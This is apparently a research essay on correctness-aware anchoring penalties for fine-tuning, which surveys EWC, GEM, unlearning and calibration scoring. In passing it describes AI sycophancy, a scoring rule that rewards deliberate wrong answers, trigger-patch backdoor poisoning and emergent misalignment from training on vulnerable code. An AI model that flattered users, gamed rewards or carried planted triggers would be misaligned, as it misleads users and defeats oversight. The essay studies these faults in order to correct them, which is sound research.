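Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) give some reason for pessimism in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They compared two model behaviours: abandoning a correct answer because the user objects without giving evidence, and correcting a wrong answer after seeing a relevant reference note. They ranked the neurons in four open models by their estimated effect on each behaviour. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both.

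When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it gave in less often, by 32.9 points, but it also corrected itself from a reference note less often, by 53.7 points. When they trained it on both behaviours, giving in fell by 26.4 points and self-correction rose by 0.9 points. Across four models and four datasets, joint training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of sixteen cases.

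A correctness signal for sycophancy therefore has to cover both behaviours. A signal that only counts how often a model changes its answer will label a justified correction as a fault. But the neuron counts don't show how well EWC could separate the two behaviours, because each neuron has many weights and the behaviours might depend on different ones.

### Permission to improve

Scoring the inputs doesn't change the shape of the penalty, which still grows when a parameter moves in either direction. In the example, the penalty on the shared weight blocks four fifths of the correction even if moving that weight would improve the honest answers.

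Yan and colleagues use a measure that distinguishes right answers that become wrong after an update, which they call negative flips, from wrong answers that become right. Negative flips can be common even when a model improves overall. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates of language models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach by Xie and colleagues that limits negative flips directly. It trains the model toward the new goal while keeping the negative flip rate at zero, or below a chosen limit, and leaves the model free to correct wrong answers.

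A similar change is possible in the derivation of EWC. Wiest starts from the requirement that training should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. One could require only that the loss doesn't rise. Near the anchor model, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n^\top v$, where $g_n$ is its gradient and $v$ is the change in the parameters. The two requirements lead to these penalties:

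$$(g_n^\top v)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; g_n^\top v)^2$$

Suppose the one-weight model assigns 90% probability to "yes" when the correct label is "no". Under the first penalty, the importance weight is 0.81 in both directions. Under the second, it is 0.81 for raising $w$, which would strengthen the error, and zero for lowering $w$, which would correct it.

Wiest doesn't develop the one-sided version, which would be harder to store. EWC can discard the old data because the squared terms from all the examples add up to a single matrix. The one-sided terms can't be combined this way, because the direction of the change determines which examples count. A developer would have to keep the old examples or their gradients, or use a cruder approximation with two importance weights per parameter, one for increases and one for decreases. The labels would also have to be correct, because if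 they repeat the false "yes", the one-sided penalty blocks the repair and allows the error to grow.

### Behaviour that nobody has judged

Giving unjudged behaviour a score of 0 means further training can erase skills that nobody thought to check, while a score of 1 makes the penalty protect unknown faults. A compromise is to use the estimated chance that the behaviour is right. For example, if the anchor model correctly answers 90 of 100 sampled questions on a subject, the unjudged questions on it could get a score of 0.9. This is reasonable on average, but it gives a rare fault nearly full protection, so developers would still have to search for faults deliberately.

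Yan and colleagues trained a new image classifier on the same photographs as an old one, and penalised differences between the two networks' outputs. To test how much to protect different outputs, they varied the penalty's strength according to whether the old network had classified each photograph correctly.

| Weight where the old network was wrong | Weight where it was right | Negative flips | New network's error rate |
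|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| 0 | 1 | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| 1 | 6 | 2.35% | 30.47% |

Training the new network to copy the old one only where the old one was right prevented fewer negative flips than copying it everywhere. Copying it everywhere but giving more weight to its correct answers worked best. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the photographs. Even a wrong output can contain useful information, such as a high probability for several breeds of dog when the photograph shows another breed.

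This suggests that ordinary mistakes should get a low score rather than zero. The evidence is weaker for EWC because EWC starts from the anchor model's own parameters, whereas Yan and colleagues trained their new network from scratch. It is also unclear how much of a flattering reply is worth keeping.

Protecting only the unjudged answers that an update is likely to break would require identifying them in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would identify such answers and found none that worked universally.

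A developer doesn't have to set all the scores in advance. The Fisher average is a sum over inputs, so the developer could split it by kind of behaviour, such as medical answers, praise and agreement with the user, and store a separate set of importance weights for each. If someone later finds a fault in one kind of behaviour, the developer can lower its score without the original data. Ten categories would require storing ten weights per parameter instead of one.

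### Calibration needs groups of answers

A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model that is 90% confident and wrong may still be well calibrated, since it should be wrong in 10% of such cases. A calibrated model has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right out of ten answers at 90% confidence. If a model gets only 70 out of 100 such answers right, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

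Developers can assess confidence with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. One example is the Brier score, $(a - q)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average score is

$$p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2 = p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2$$

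The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average score is 0.25 if it states 90% confidence and 0.21 if it states 70%. The overconfident model still scores better on every correct answer, so its disadvantage appears only when the scores are averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

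The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, rewards a right answer with $\log q$ and a wrong one with $\log(1 - q)$. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) proves that the average reward is highest at $q = p$ by setting its slope, $p/q - (1 - p)/(1 - q)$, to zero.

The choice of scoring rule matters when training also rewards correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the logarithmic score can then encourage deliberate mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ after the logarithmic penalty. A model could do better by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. With the Brier score, the honest attempt earns an average of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, so it remains the better choice.

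A penalty that took calibration into account would need to score an answer and its confidence separately. A correct medical answer stated with 90% confidence might get a score of 1 for its content, but a low score for its confidence if only 70% of such answers are right. The confidence score also depends on which questions are grouped together. If a model's answers are always stated with 90% confidence, and 80% of its medical answers and 100% of its history answers are right, it looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two.

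### Why not train on the signal directly?

A developer who can recognise good answers could reward them and leave out the penalty. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without an anchoring penalty, using a reward that combined correctness with the Brier score. On factual questions that required several steps, the model had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after training for correctness alone. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also reports lower calibration error on 965 held-out questions after training with such rewards.

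However, direct training may damage behaviour that the signal doesn't cover. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues first trained one model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It became the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suggest that catastrophic forgetting may have been the cause.

The two-weight example shows what a correctness score could add. One weight affects both honest and flattering answers, and the other affects only flattering ones. The table compares ordinary EWC, EWC with a stronger correction, and EWC with the flattering inputs scored at 0.

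| Training | Share of the fault removed | Movement of the shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 55% | 9% |
| EWC with ten times the weight on the correction loss | 92% | 15% |
| EWC with correctness scores | 100% | 0% |

The last column gives the movement as a percentage of the distance that would remove the fault using the shared weight alone. Training harder removes more of the fault but disturbs the honest answers more. With correctness scores, the correction changes only the weight that serves the flattery. A real network is unlikely to separate flattery from honest answers this neatly, so the gain would be smaller.

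The objection is strongest when the developer can also keep examples of the good behaviour and mix them into the new training. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, methods that did this with a few hundred safety examples preserved refusals much better than EWC did. A correctness-weighted penalty is therefore most useful when a developer can score the old examples but can't keep them.

### What if the judge shares the raters' faults?

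Suppose a judge assesses each answer correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to flattery. Honest answers then get an average score of 0.8 and flattering ones 0.2. For a weight that contributes only to flattery, the share of the correction that takes effect rises from 50% to 83%. If the judge does no better than chance, all scores average 0.5, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

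A judge that systematically scores agreement too highly is worse than no judge. It gives high scores to flattery and low scores to honest disagreement, so the penalty preserves the flattery and leaves the honesty unprotected. A judge can have this bias and still be accurate overall. If users state a false belief in 5% of the test conversations, a judge that always approves of agreement could be right 95% of the time and wrong whenever the user is mistaken. Wiest similarly warns that a badly chosen target can make a penalty "protect the wrong behavior" even when the mathematics works as intended.

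A judge is still useful if its errors come from a different source than the model's. A calculator won't return 112 instead of 102 because the user seems sure of it, and the outcome of an election doesn't depend on how confidently someone forecast it. Developers can test a judge by showing it the same answer with and without the user's stated belief. If the score changes, the judge shares the model's fault. These checks work well for arithmetic and forecasts, but they help much less when a model praises a mediocre poem.

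### Is a penalty that does not judge safer?

An ordinary penalty resists harmful training without anyone having to recognise the harm. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as code with hidden vulnerabilities. This kind of training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects too, and a KL penalty towards the original model was quite effective at preventing that. Correctness scores would add a new way to attack the model, because anyone who could set the scores for refusals to 0 would remove the penalty's protection of those refusals.

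But the ordinary penalty also resists good changes. In the same study, the KL penalty made it harder for models to learn a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. The best overall results came from mixing selected ordinary examples into the training. The original model assigned these examples a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. This method depends on a judgement about which models are good and which are bad. The researchers also assumed that the original model was well aligned. If it were sycophantic, the penalty's resistance to change would be much less valuable.

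The requirements depend on who controls the training. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could apply an ordinary penalty when training on their data, and lower the importance scores only for corrections that its own staff have reviewed. That would keep most of the protection against malicious customers while letting the company repair known faults. Neither the ordinary penalty nor the adjusted one helps against someone who has the model's weights and can set the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, to zero.

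### Questions without a correct answer

Some questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants or how much privacy to give up for security, have no factual answer on which to base a score. If 60% of people approve of a model's position, a score of 0.6 would measure the position's popularity but look like a 60% chance that the position is correct. Proper scoring rules don't help, because they compare stated confidence with an outcome, and these questions have none.

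A score of 1 protects whatever position the anchor model already takes, while a score of 0 lets the new training data determine the position, and those data also reflect someone's values. Since neither score is neutral, developers have to choose which positions to protect, and they should record that choice separately from their judgements of fact.

Developers can still check some related behaviour. If a model supports higher immigration when the user seems progressive and opposes it when the user seems conservative, it is tailoring its opinion to the user, whichever position is better. They can also check the model's supporting factual claims, such as how many people arrived last year. But a model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer would pass a consistency test, and one that sensibly adapts food advice to a user's religion might fail it.

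## How far do existing methods meet these requirements?

Several existing methods treat some old behaviour differently from the rest, although most come from research on forgetting and privacy and weren't designed to preserve correct behaviour. They differ most in what determines which behaviour the model keeps. In some it depends on how long the model has trained, in others on whether old behaviour interferes with a new task, and in others on examples or labels that a person has supplied.

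### Waiting until the agent has practised

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who introduced EWC, used a simple rule to decide what to protect. They trained agents on ten Atari video games in random order, with returns to earlier games, and added a penalty for a game only after an agent had played at least 20 million frames of it. These agents learned to play several games, while agents without the penalty never learned more than one.

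The rule avoids preserving an agent's clumsy early play. Practice was also a reasonable proxy for skill, because this type of agent can learn to play all ten games at least as well as a person. But the number of frames only measures how long an agent has practiced, so one that repeated a poor strategy for 20 million frames would get the same protection as one that had mastered the game.

A minimum score would be a better test than practice, and every Atari game has a score. But it would still protect all of the agent's play in a game, including any bad habits that don't prevent a good total score. Practice is an even worse guide for a language model, because a chat model whose training rewarded flattery has had plenty of practice at it.

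### Forgetting what obstructs the new task

Old knowledge can make a new task harder to learn. To reduce this interference, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, added a second penalty to EWC. The developer first trains a separate set of parameters, $\theta^e$, on the new task alone, and computes their Fisher information, $F^e$. The main network then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda_e \sum_i F^e_i (\theta_i - \theta^e_i)^2$$

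Here $L_{\text{EWC}}$ is the usual EWC loss, which includes the penalty for moving away from the old parameters. The second penalty pulls the network towards the parameters fitted to the new task, most strongly for the parameters that most affect performance on that task. The developer can discard $\theta^e$ and $F^e$ afterwards.

The second penalty comes from a change to the Bayesian argument for EWC. Instead of using the whole posterior from the old task as the prior for the new one, AFEC uses a mixture:

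$$p_m(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid D_A)^{1-\beta} \, p(\theta)^{\beta}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior from before the old task, and $\beta$ is the forgetting factor, which ranges from 0, where the network keeps all the old evidence, to 1, where it discards all of it. The strength of the second penalty, $\lambda_e$, is proportional to $\beta/(1-\beta)$. In theory the best $\beta$ is the one that makes the new task's data most probable. This value is too hard to calculate, so the developer searches a grid of values.

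In the earlier example, the parameter stood at 1 after the old task, and the new task would draw it to 3. With $\lambda F = 9$, EWC stopped it at 1.2. Adding a second penalty of equal strength, centred on 3, moves it to 2.05. Making the new task's loss ten times as heavy would have the same effect in this simple case. In a real network the two approaches can differ, because the second penalty pulls towards a fixed solution.

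Wang and colleagues tested AFEC on two image tasks that contradict each other. They placed the ten CIFAR-10 classes at equal distances around a circle and trained a network to predict the angle of each image's class. The second task put the classes in a different order, so the same cat photograph needed a different answer. A stronger EWC penalty preserved the first arrangement better but made the second harder to learn. For LeNet, a small network, average accuracy over the two tasks was 29.2% without a penalty, 39.9% with EWC and 44.5% with AFEC.

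They then froze everything except a final linear layer and trained that layer on a third task, which used the first arrangement rotated by a fixed angle. A network that had kept useful knowledge of the first arrangement should learn this task well. The table shows accuracy averaged over five rotations.

| Network | No penalty | EWC | AFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 38.93% | 35.87% | 40.90% |
| VGG11 | 80.37% | 76.66% | 83.81% |
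| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 84.30% | 82.25% | 86.30% |
| ResNet10 | 85.69% | 84.96% | 87.80% |

On all four networks, EWC did worse than training without a penalty, though the gap for ResNet10 is smaller than the variation between runs. EWC may have done worse because it held the features in a compromise that suited neither arrangement. So retaining accuracy on an old task doesn't guarantee that a network keeps features it can reuse.

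Neither arrangement of the classes was more correct than the other, so the experiment tests only how well a network handles conflict.

Jiang, Chan and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), they had a model unlearn some of its own answers while it learned a new subject. They began by having Llama3.2-1B answer questions from other subjects, because the data from its original training were unavailable. Each answer $x$ then received a score, which they call forgetting confidence:

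$$FC(x) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i F^L_i \left(\theta^A_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i} - \theta^L_i\right)^2$$

In this formula, $\theta^L$ is the model's parameters after ordinary training on the new subject, and $F^L$ is the Fisher information for that subject. The first two terms in the bracket give the parameters after one training step of size $\eta$ on the old answer. The score is high if that step would leave the model far from what the new subject needs.

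Suppose a parameter has a value of 1 and Fisher information of 1, and the new subject requires a value of 3. If a step on one answer would move the parameter to 0.5, that answer scores 3.1, while an answer whose step would move it to 1.5 scores 1.1. The model unlearns the first answer before the second, even if the first is true and the second is false.

For every seven examples the model learned during training, it unlearned one high-scoring answer by taking a small step that made the answer less likely. Jiang and colleagues tested this on mathematics, elementary science, sentiment, dentistry and psychology. When the answers to unlearn could come from all four of the other subjects, average accuracy rose from 39.12% to 40.91%, with a gain in every subject.

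Results were less consistent when the method could unlearn answers from only one subject. Unlearning dental answers raised accuracy in mathematics from 19.7% to about 21.8%, but unlearning science answers lowered accuracy in dentistry from 36.9% to about 35.2%. The researchers suggest that the science answers conflicted too little with dentistry for unlearning them to help. The score does not depend on whether an answer was right.

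Whether a behaviour conflicts with a new task doesn't reliably show whether it is a fault. Training a model to write sales copy may conflict with its honest caution about a product, and a method that removes conflict would weaken that caution. Training it to write Python may not conflict with its flattery, so the flattery would remain. Conflict is a good guide to a model's faults only if the new task is itself a reliable correction. In that case, whoever checked the correction data has judged what counts as a fault, and these methods add a way to act on that judgement.

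### Comparing weights for wanted and unwanted behaviour

A developer who has examples of a fault can use the Fisher information to find which parameters matter more to the fault than to the rest of the model's behaviour. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) used this comparison to reduce hallucination, which it defines as statements that the supplied documents don't support.

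They first trained a dialogue model on ordinary conversations. They then trained a copy on hallucinated replies to make an "anti-expert", a model that shows the fault more strongly. Subtracting the dialogue model's parameters, $\theta^A$, from the anti-expert's gives $\tau$, the change associated with the fault. The corrected parameters are

$$\theta'_i = \frac{\lambda_0 F^A_i \, \theta^A_i - \lambda_1 F^{-}_i \, \tau_i}{\lambda_0 F^A_i + \lambda_1 F^{-}_i}$$

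$F^A$ is an empirical Fisher that measures each parameter's importance for ordinary dialogue, and $F^-$ does the same for hallucinated replies. Parameters that matter mostly for ordinary dialogue stay nearly the same, while those that matter mostly for hallucination change more.

The formula also shrinks parameters that matter to hallucination whether or not hallucination training moved them, which the idea of subtracting a fault doesn't suggest. Suppose a parameter is 1 in the dialogue model and hallucination training left it at 1, so $\tau$ is zero. If the two weighted importances are equal, the formula still halves the parameter to 0.5.

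People had already labelled hallucinated replies in one of the datasets, a collection of conversations based on Wikipedia. For the others, Daheim and colleagues made artificial examples by pairing a reply with a document from an unrelated conversation. The artificial examples worked about as well as the human-labelled ones. A developer could produce examples of sycophancy just as easily by having a user propose a wrong sum and a model confirm it.

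The table shows an automatic hallucination score (lower is better) for a model with 250 million parameters. Plain subtraction removes a fixed fraction of $\tau$ without using the Fisher information. Control markers are labels added during training that let the developer request a reply faithful to the document.

| Starting model | Correction | Wikipedia conversations | Customer-service conversations |
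|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue model | None | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary dialogue model | Plain subtraction | 19.4 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary dialogue model | Elastic Weight Removal | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| Model with control markers | None | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| Model with control markers | Plain subtraction | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Model with control markers | Elastic Weight Removal | 5.7 | 2.3 |

Both corrections reduced hallucination. Fisher weighting beat plain subtraction on the Wikipedia conversations but lost to it on the customer-service ones, so this measure doesn't clearly show whether the weighting helps. The evidence for it is stronger in human ratings, for which three annotators judged whether the supplied source supported everything in a reply. On the Wikipedia conversations, 85.5% of replies passed with control markers alone, 88.8% after plain subtraction and 96.8% after Elastic Weight Removal, which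 uses Fisher weighting.

The corrected models also copied more text from their documents and were worse at carrying a conversation forward. To offset the copying, the researchers trained an expert on replies that paraphrased well and added its change to the model. On the Wikipedia conversations, the resulting model was slightly more faithful and slightly better at paraphrasing than the original, but much less faithful than the best version. Training a model only to resist pressure had a similar side effect in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

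### Shrinking the responsible parameters

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink parameters on purpose. Their method, SSD, compares each parameter's Fisher information on a "forget set", the examples a developer wants the model to forget, with its Fisher information on all the training data. If the first is more than $\alpha$ times the second, the parameter changes to

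$$\theta'_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F^D_i}{F^f_i},\, 1\right) \theta_i$$

$F^f$ is a parameter's importance for the forget set, and $F^D$ is its importance for all the training data. Many of the tests used $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. With those settings, a parameter 50 times as important for the forget set as for all the training data would shrink to 2% of its value, while one five times as important would keep its value. As with EWC, the developer can compute $F^D$ once and then discard the training data.

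When the researchers made an image classifier forget rockets, its accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other 99 classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%. The method changed 1.7% of the parameters.

However, SSD can remove a behaviour without correcting it. If it shrinks the one-weight model's weight from 2.2 to 0.044 (2% of its original value), the probability of the false "yes" falls from 90% to 51%. The model is then close to guessing, and it still hasn't learned that the answer is "no".

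The threshold also keeps the method from removing common faults, because the average over all the training data includes the forget set. If the forget set makes up a tenth of the data, a parameter's importance to that set can be at most ten times its average importance over all the data, so no parameter can exceed a threshold of ten. A developer could lower the threshold, but the method would then damage more parameters that other behaviour needs. Foster and colleagues list forgetting large amounts of data as an open problem.

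The results of a later test depended heavily on the type of fault. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* what a developer can do after finding only some of the faulty training data. They gave image classifiers one of two faults. For the first, they added a small patch of white pixels to some training images and labelled all of those images as one class, so that the patch triggered that answer. For the second, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then varied how many of the faulty images the developer had identified, from 10% to 100%.

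SSD removed the effect of the white patch even when the developer had identified only 10% of the faulty images. But it did nothing to repair the confusion between cats and dogs. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected images in the white-patch test, by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

The importance ratios suggest why. With the white patch, a few parameters mattered up to about 800 times as much to the faulty images as to the rest, while no ratio reached 200 with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues conclude that a few parameters connected the patch to its false label, whereas the confusion between classes was spread through the network.

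Sycophancy may be closer to the confused classes. A user's stated belief can trigger it, much as the patch triggers a label, but the model should respond to the same words with honest agreement when the user is right. Ma and colleagues found that most of the top neurons for giving in also mattered for justified corrections, which fits this comparison. If the two behaviours share that many parameters, shrinking the ones responsible for sycophancy would damage justified corrections too.

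### When some of the bad data remain hidden

Even retraining a model from scratch without the known faulty data, seemingly the safest repair, can leave a fault in place if the developer has missed some of that data. Goel and colleagues found that retraining did nothing to remove the white-patch fault until the developer had identified at least 80% of the faulty images, even though these made up only 1% of the training data. The model learned the fault again from the images that the developer had missed.

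Anchoring has a similar weakness. If a developer removes the known sycophantic examples from EWC's reference data but misses others, the missed examples still add to the importance weights. The old parameters, $\theta^A$, also still reflect all the sycophantic examples, including the removed ones. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods of removing faulty data get rapidly worse when less than 80% of that data has been identified.

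Developers can find more of the bad data by working backwards from the behaviour it causes. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. With as little as one affected test example, the method can trace deliberately planted faults to the training examples that caused them. The developer then retrains the model without those examples.

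Searching for training examples by their effect could help with sycophancy, because it could find examples that look harmless on their own. Filters that look for sycophantic examples seem to miss most of the cause. But sycophancy may come from small influences spread over a very large number of examples, unlike planted faults, which come from a distinct group. The developer also needs the old training data, which EWC was meant to make unnecessary.

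### Replacing one behaviour while anchoring the rest

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, used EWC itself to make image generators forget a concept. Their derivation runs the Bayesian argument for EWC backwards. If $D_f$ is the data to forget and $D_r$ is the rest, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_r) = \log p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) - \log p(D_f \mid \theta) + \text{constant}$$

EWC's penalty approximates the first term on the right, which comes from the trained model. Subtracting the second term removes the evidence from the unwanted data. A developer who discovered that some old ratings rewarded flattery would want to do this.

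The direct version failed when Heng and Soh used it to make a generator of handwritten digits forget how to draw a zero. The generator still drew zeros, and its other digits got worse. One reason is that these generators compute only a lower bound on the probability of an image, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the probability. Heng and Soh's final method instead trains the model to produce a substitute whenever someone requests the unwanted concept. It also applies the EWC penalty and replays the original model's images of everything else.

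The penalty has only one set of importance weights, computed on all the concepts, including the one to be forgotten. It therefore partly protects what the training is meant to remove. The table shows the results of training a CIFAR-10 generator to produce random noise in place of aeroplanes. The second column is the average probability that a separate classifier assigned to "aeroplane" for the new images. The last column is a standard measure of image quality for the other classes, where lower is better.

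| Training | Probability of "aeroplane" | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.9% | 9.67 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 70.0% | 19.3 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 15.6% | 9.08 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 14.2% | 8.41 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 23.5% | 8.33 |
| $\lambda = 10$, no replay | 73.7% | 126 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 50 to 100 brought back some of the unwanted concept. Heng and Soh also see signs of this leakage at 50, where the classifier was less uncertain about the new images than at 10. These results are direct evidence that a strong EWC penalty can protect behaviour the developer wants to remove. But the weakest penalty also left much of the concept in place, and the simple formula for what share of a correction gets through doesn't predict that.

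Their method worked well on specific concepts. After they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw an ordinary middle-aged man when a prompt named Brad Pitt, a face detector's average score for the actor fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The method worked less well on nudity, which prompts can suggest without naming, such as by mentioning an artist's style. Sycophancy is probably more like nudity in this respect, because users can invite flattery in many ways.

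The person who chooses which concept to erase and what replaces it judges what counts as a fault. Heng and Soh warn that someone could use the method to erase historical events. No one checks the images that the old model generates for replay, so faults in the concepts the developer wants to keep also survive.

### Forbidding damage but allowing repair

None of these methods directly gives a model permission to improve its old behaviour. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, do this with a constraint in place of a penalty. Their method, GEM, stores some labelled examples from each old task. The model may learn the new task in any way that doesn't raise its loss on the stored examples:

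$$\text{minimise } L_B(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k(\theta) \le L_k(\theta^{\text{old}}) \ \text{ for every old task } k$$

$L_k$ is the average loss on the stored examples of task $k$, and $\theta^{\text{old}}$ is the parameters before training on the new task.

To enforce this, GEM compares gradients before each step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new loss and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss on old task $k$. If $g^\top g_k$ is zero or positive for every old task, a small step shouldn't raise any of the old losses, so GEM uses $g$ unchanged. If any product is negative, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that makes every product zero or positive.

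This closest gradient takes time to find when there are many tasks. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) simplifies the method by limiting only the average loss over all the stored examples. With a single combined gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, a step that breaks the rule changes to

$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}} \, g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, if the new task's gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the stored examples' gradient is $(0, 1)$, their dot product is $-1$ and the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$. The update still changes the first weight but not the second.

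Both methods give the one-sided protection that EWC's squared penalty can't provide, as long as the stored labels are correct. A label that repeats an error blocks its repair completely, whereas EWC would only resist the repair.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks in sequence, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with GEM and 55% with EWC. Later training raised accuracy on the earlier tasks by an average of 5 points with GEM, but lowered it by 19 with EWC. With five passes, later training lowered it by 2 points with GEM. So if a method allows performance on earlier tasks to improve, later training can improve it, at least when the tasks have a lot in common.

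A-GEM constrains only the average loss over stored examples, so it can allow some of them to get worse. If the loss falls by 0.1 on each of 90 stored examples and rises by 0.5 on each of ten others, the total loss falls by 4 and A-GEM allows the change. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes A-GEM as relaxing GEM by replacing one constraint per earlier task with one overall. A developer who wanted to reduce sycophancy could use GEM's separate constraints for different kinds of behaviour, such as agreeing with true claims and accepting justified corrections, so that training could not improve one by making the other worse.

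Averaging within each group is useful for calibration. Suppose a model can't tell ten questions apart and gets seven right while stating 90% confidence in every answer. Lowering its confidence to 70% raises the loss on the seven right answers, so a rule that protected each example separately would resist the change. But the average loss over the ten falls from 0.76 to 0.61, so GEM would allow it. This works because the usual training loss is a form of the logarithmic score.

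A constraint only limits the harm that new training can do. If the new data teach Python and have nothing to do with flattery, a model can satisfy every constraint and remain as sycophantic as before. However, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mention a small adjustment that favours steps that also improve the old tasks.

### Checked labels or stored outputs?

To correct a fault actively, a developer can replay stored examples during the new training, but the result depends on which answers are paired with them. Many methods, including Learning without Forgetting, use the old model's outputs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that holding a model to its old predictions makes improvement on old tasks impossible.

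The table shows what happens to the false "yes" when a developer trains the one-weight model towards "no" and replays the same question with different stored answers. The replay weight is how much the replayed example counts relative to the correction.

| Stored answer | False "yes" at replay weight 1 | False "yes" at replay weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's output (90% "yes") | 45% | 82% |
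| Old label that repeats the error ("yes") | 50% | 91% |
| Checked label ("no") | Falls towards 0% | Falls towards 0% |

An unchecked label is slightly worse than the model's own output, because it trains the model to answer "yes" with complete certainty. The benefit of using labels therefore comes from checking them.

Alssum and colleagues' experiments couldn't show this difference. Replaying stored outputs and constraining gradients both kept harmful compliance below 1% after maths training, but the anchor model's refusals were probably almost all correct to begin with. A useful comparison would need a model with a known fault, such as confirming wrong sums.

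Training on checked labels can damage calibration if a developer has only a few of them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warn that training directly on a small store of examples makes a model overfit to them. A model that memorises 500 answers may become almost certain of each one, and could then become too certain of its wrong answers to similar questions. Replaying the old model's stored outputs avoids this if that model was well calibrated. A sensible compromise is to replay the old outputs where the judge finds both the answer and the confidence sound, and to replay checked labels elsewhere.

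Checking a few hundred examples is feasible. At two minutes each, 500 would take one person about 17 hours. Examples in subjects that need an expert would cost more to check.

### The methods against the requirements

A developer who can keep some old examples could already assemble much of what a correctness-aware penalty needs. Checked labels show which behaviour is correct, ordinary gradients show which parameters affect it, and separate GEM constraints allow the model to improve. Where good and bad behaviour depend on the same weights, the constraints can stop a correction from doing harm, but they can't guarantee that a harmless correction exists.

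A developer who must delete the old examples has fewer options. Elastic Weight Removal and SSD show that separate importance weights can store some of a judge's information, but each method edits the parameters only once and doesn't protect the model during later training. Keeping such weights for use in EWC would be a natural next step. The table compares each method with the five requirements, assuming the judge supplies the correctness signal.

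| Method | Judge | Traces behaviour to parameters? | Separates good from bad behaviour? | Allows improvement? | What happens to unjudged behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC with the Atari waiting rule | Amount of practice | Yes, for each game as a whole | No | No; the penalty resists all change | It gets full protection after enough practice |
| AFEC | Success on the new task | Yes, for each task as a whole | No; it separates old from new | Only where the new task requires it | EWC protects it, less firmly where the new task pulls |
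| Unlearning by conflict (Jiang and colleagues) | Conflict with the new task | Yes, for each answer | No; it separates conflicting from compatible | Yes; it has no anchor | It has no protection |
| Elastic Weight Removal | Labelled or artificial examples of the fault | Yes, by comparing two Fishers | Partly | Yes, in a single edit | Most of it stays, with some side effects |
| SSD | Whoever picks the forget set | Yes, by comparing two Fishers | Only if few parameters carry the fault | It removes a fault but teaches no replacement | It stays unless it needs the shrunken parameters |
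| Selective Amnesia | Whoever picks the concept and its substitute | Only through ordinary training; one Fisher covers everything | Partly; better for specific concepts | For the chosen concept only | The penalty and replay preserve it, faults included |
| GEM and A-GEM | Labels on stored examples | Yes, at every step | Partly; GEM can protect each group separately | Yes | It has no direct protection |
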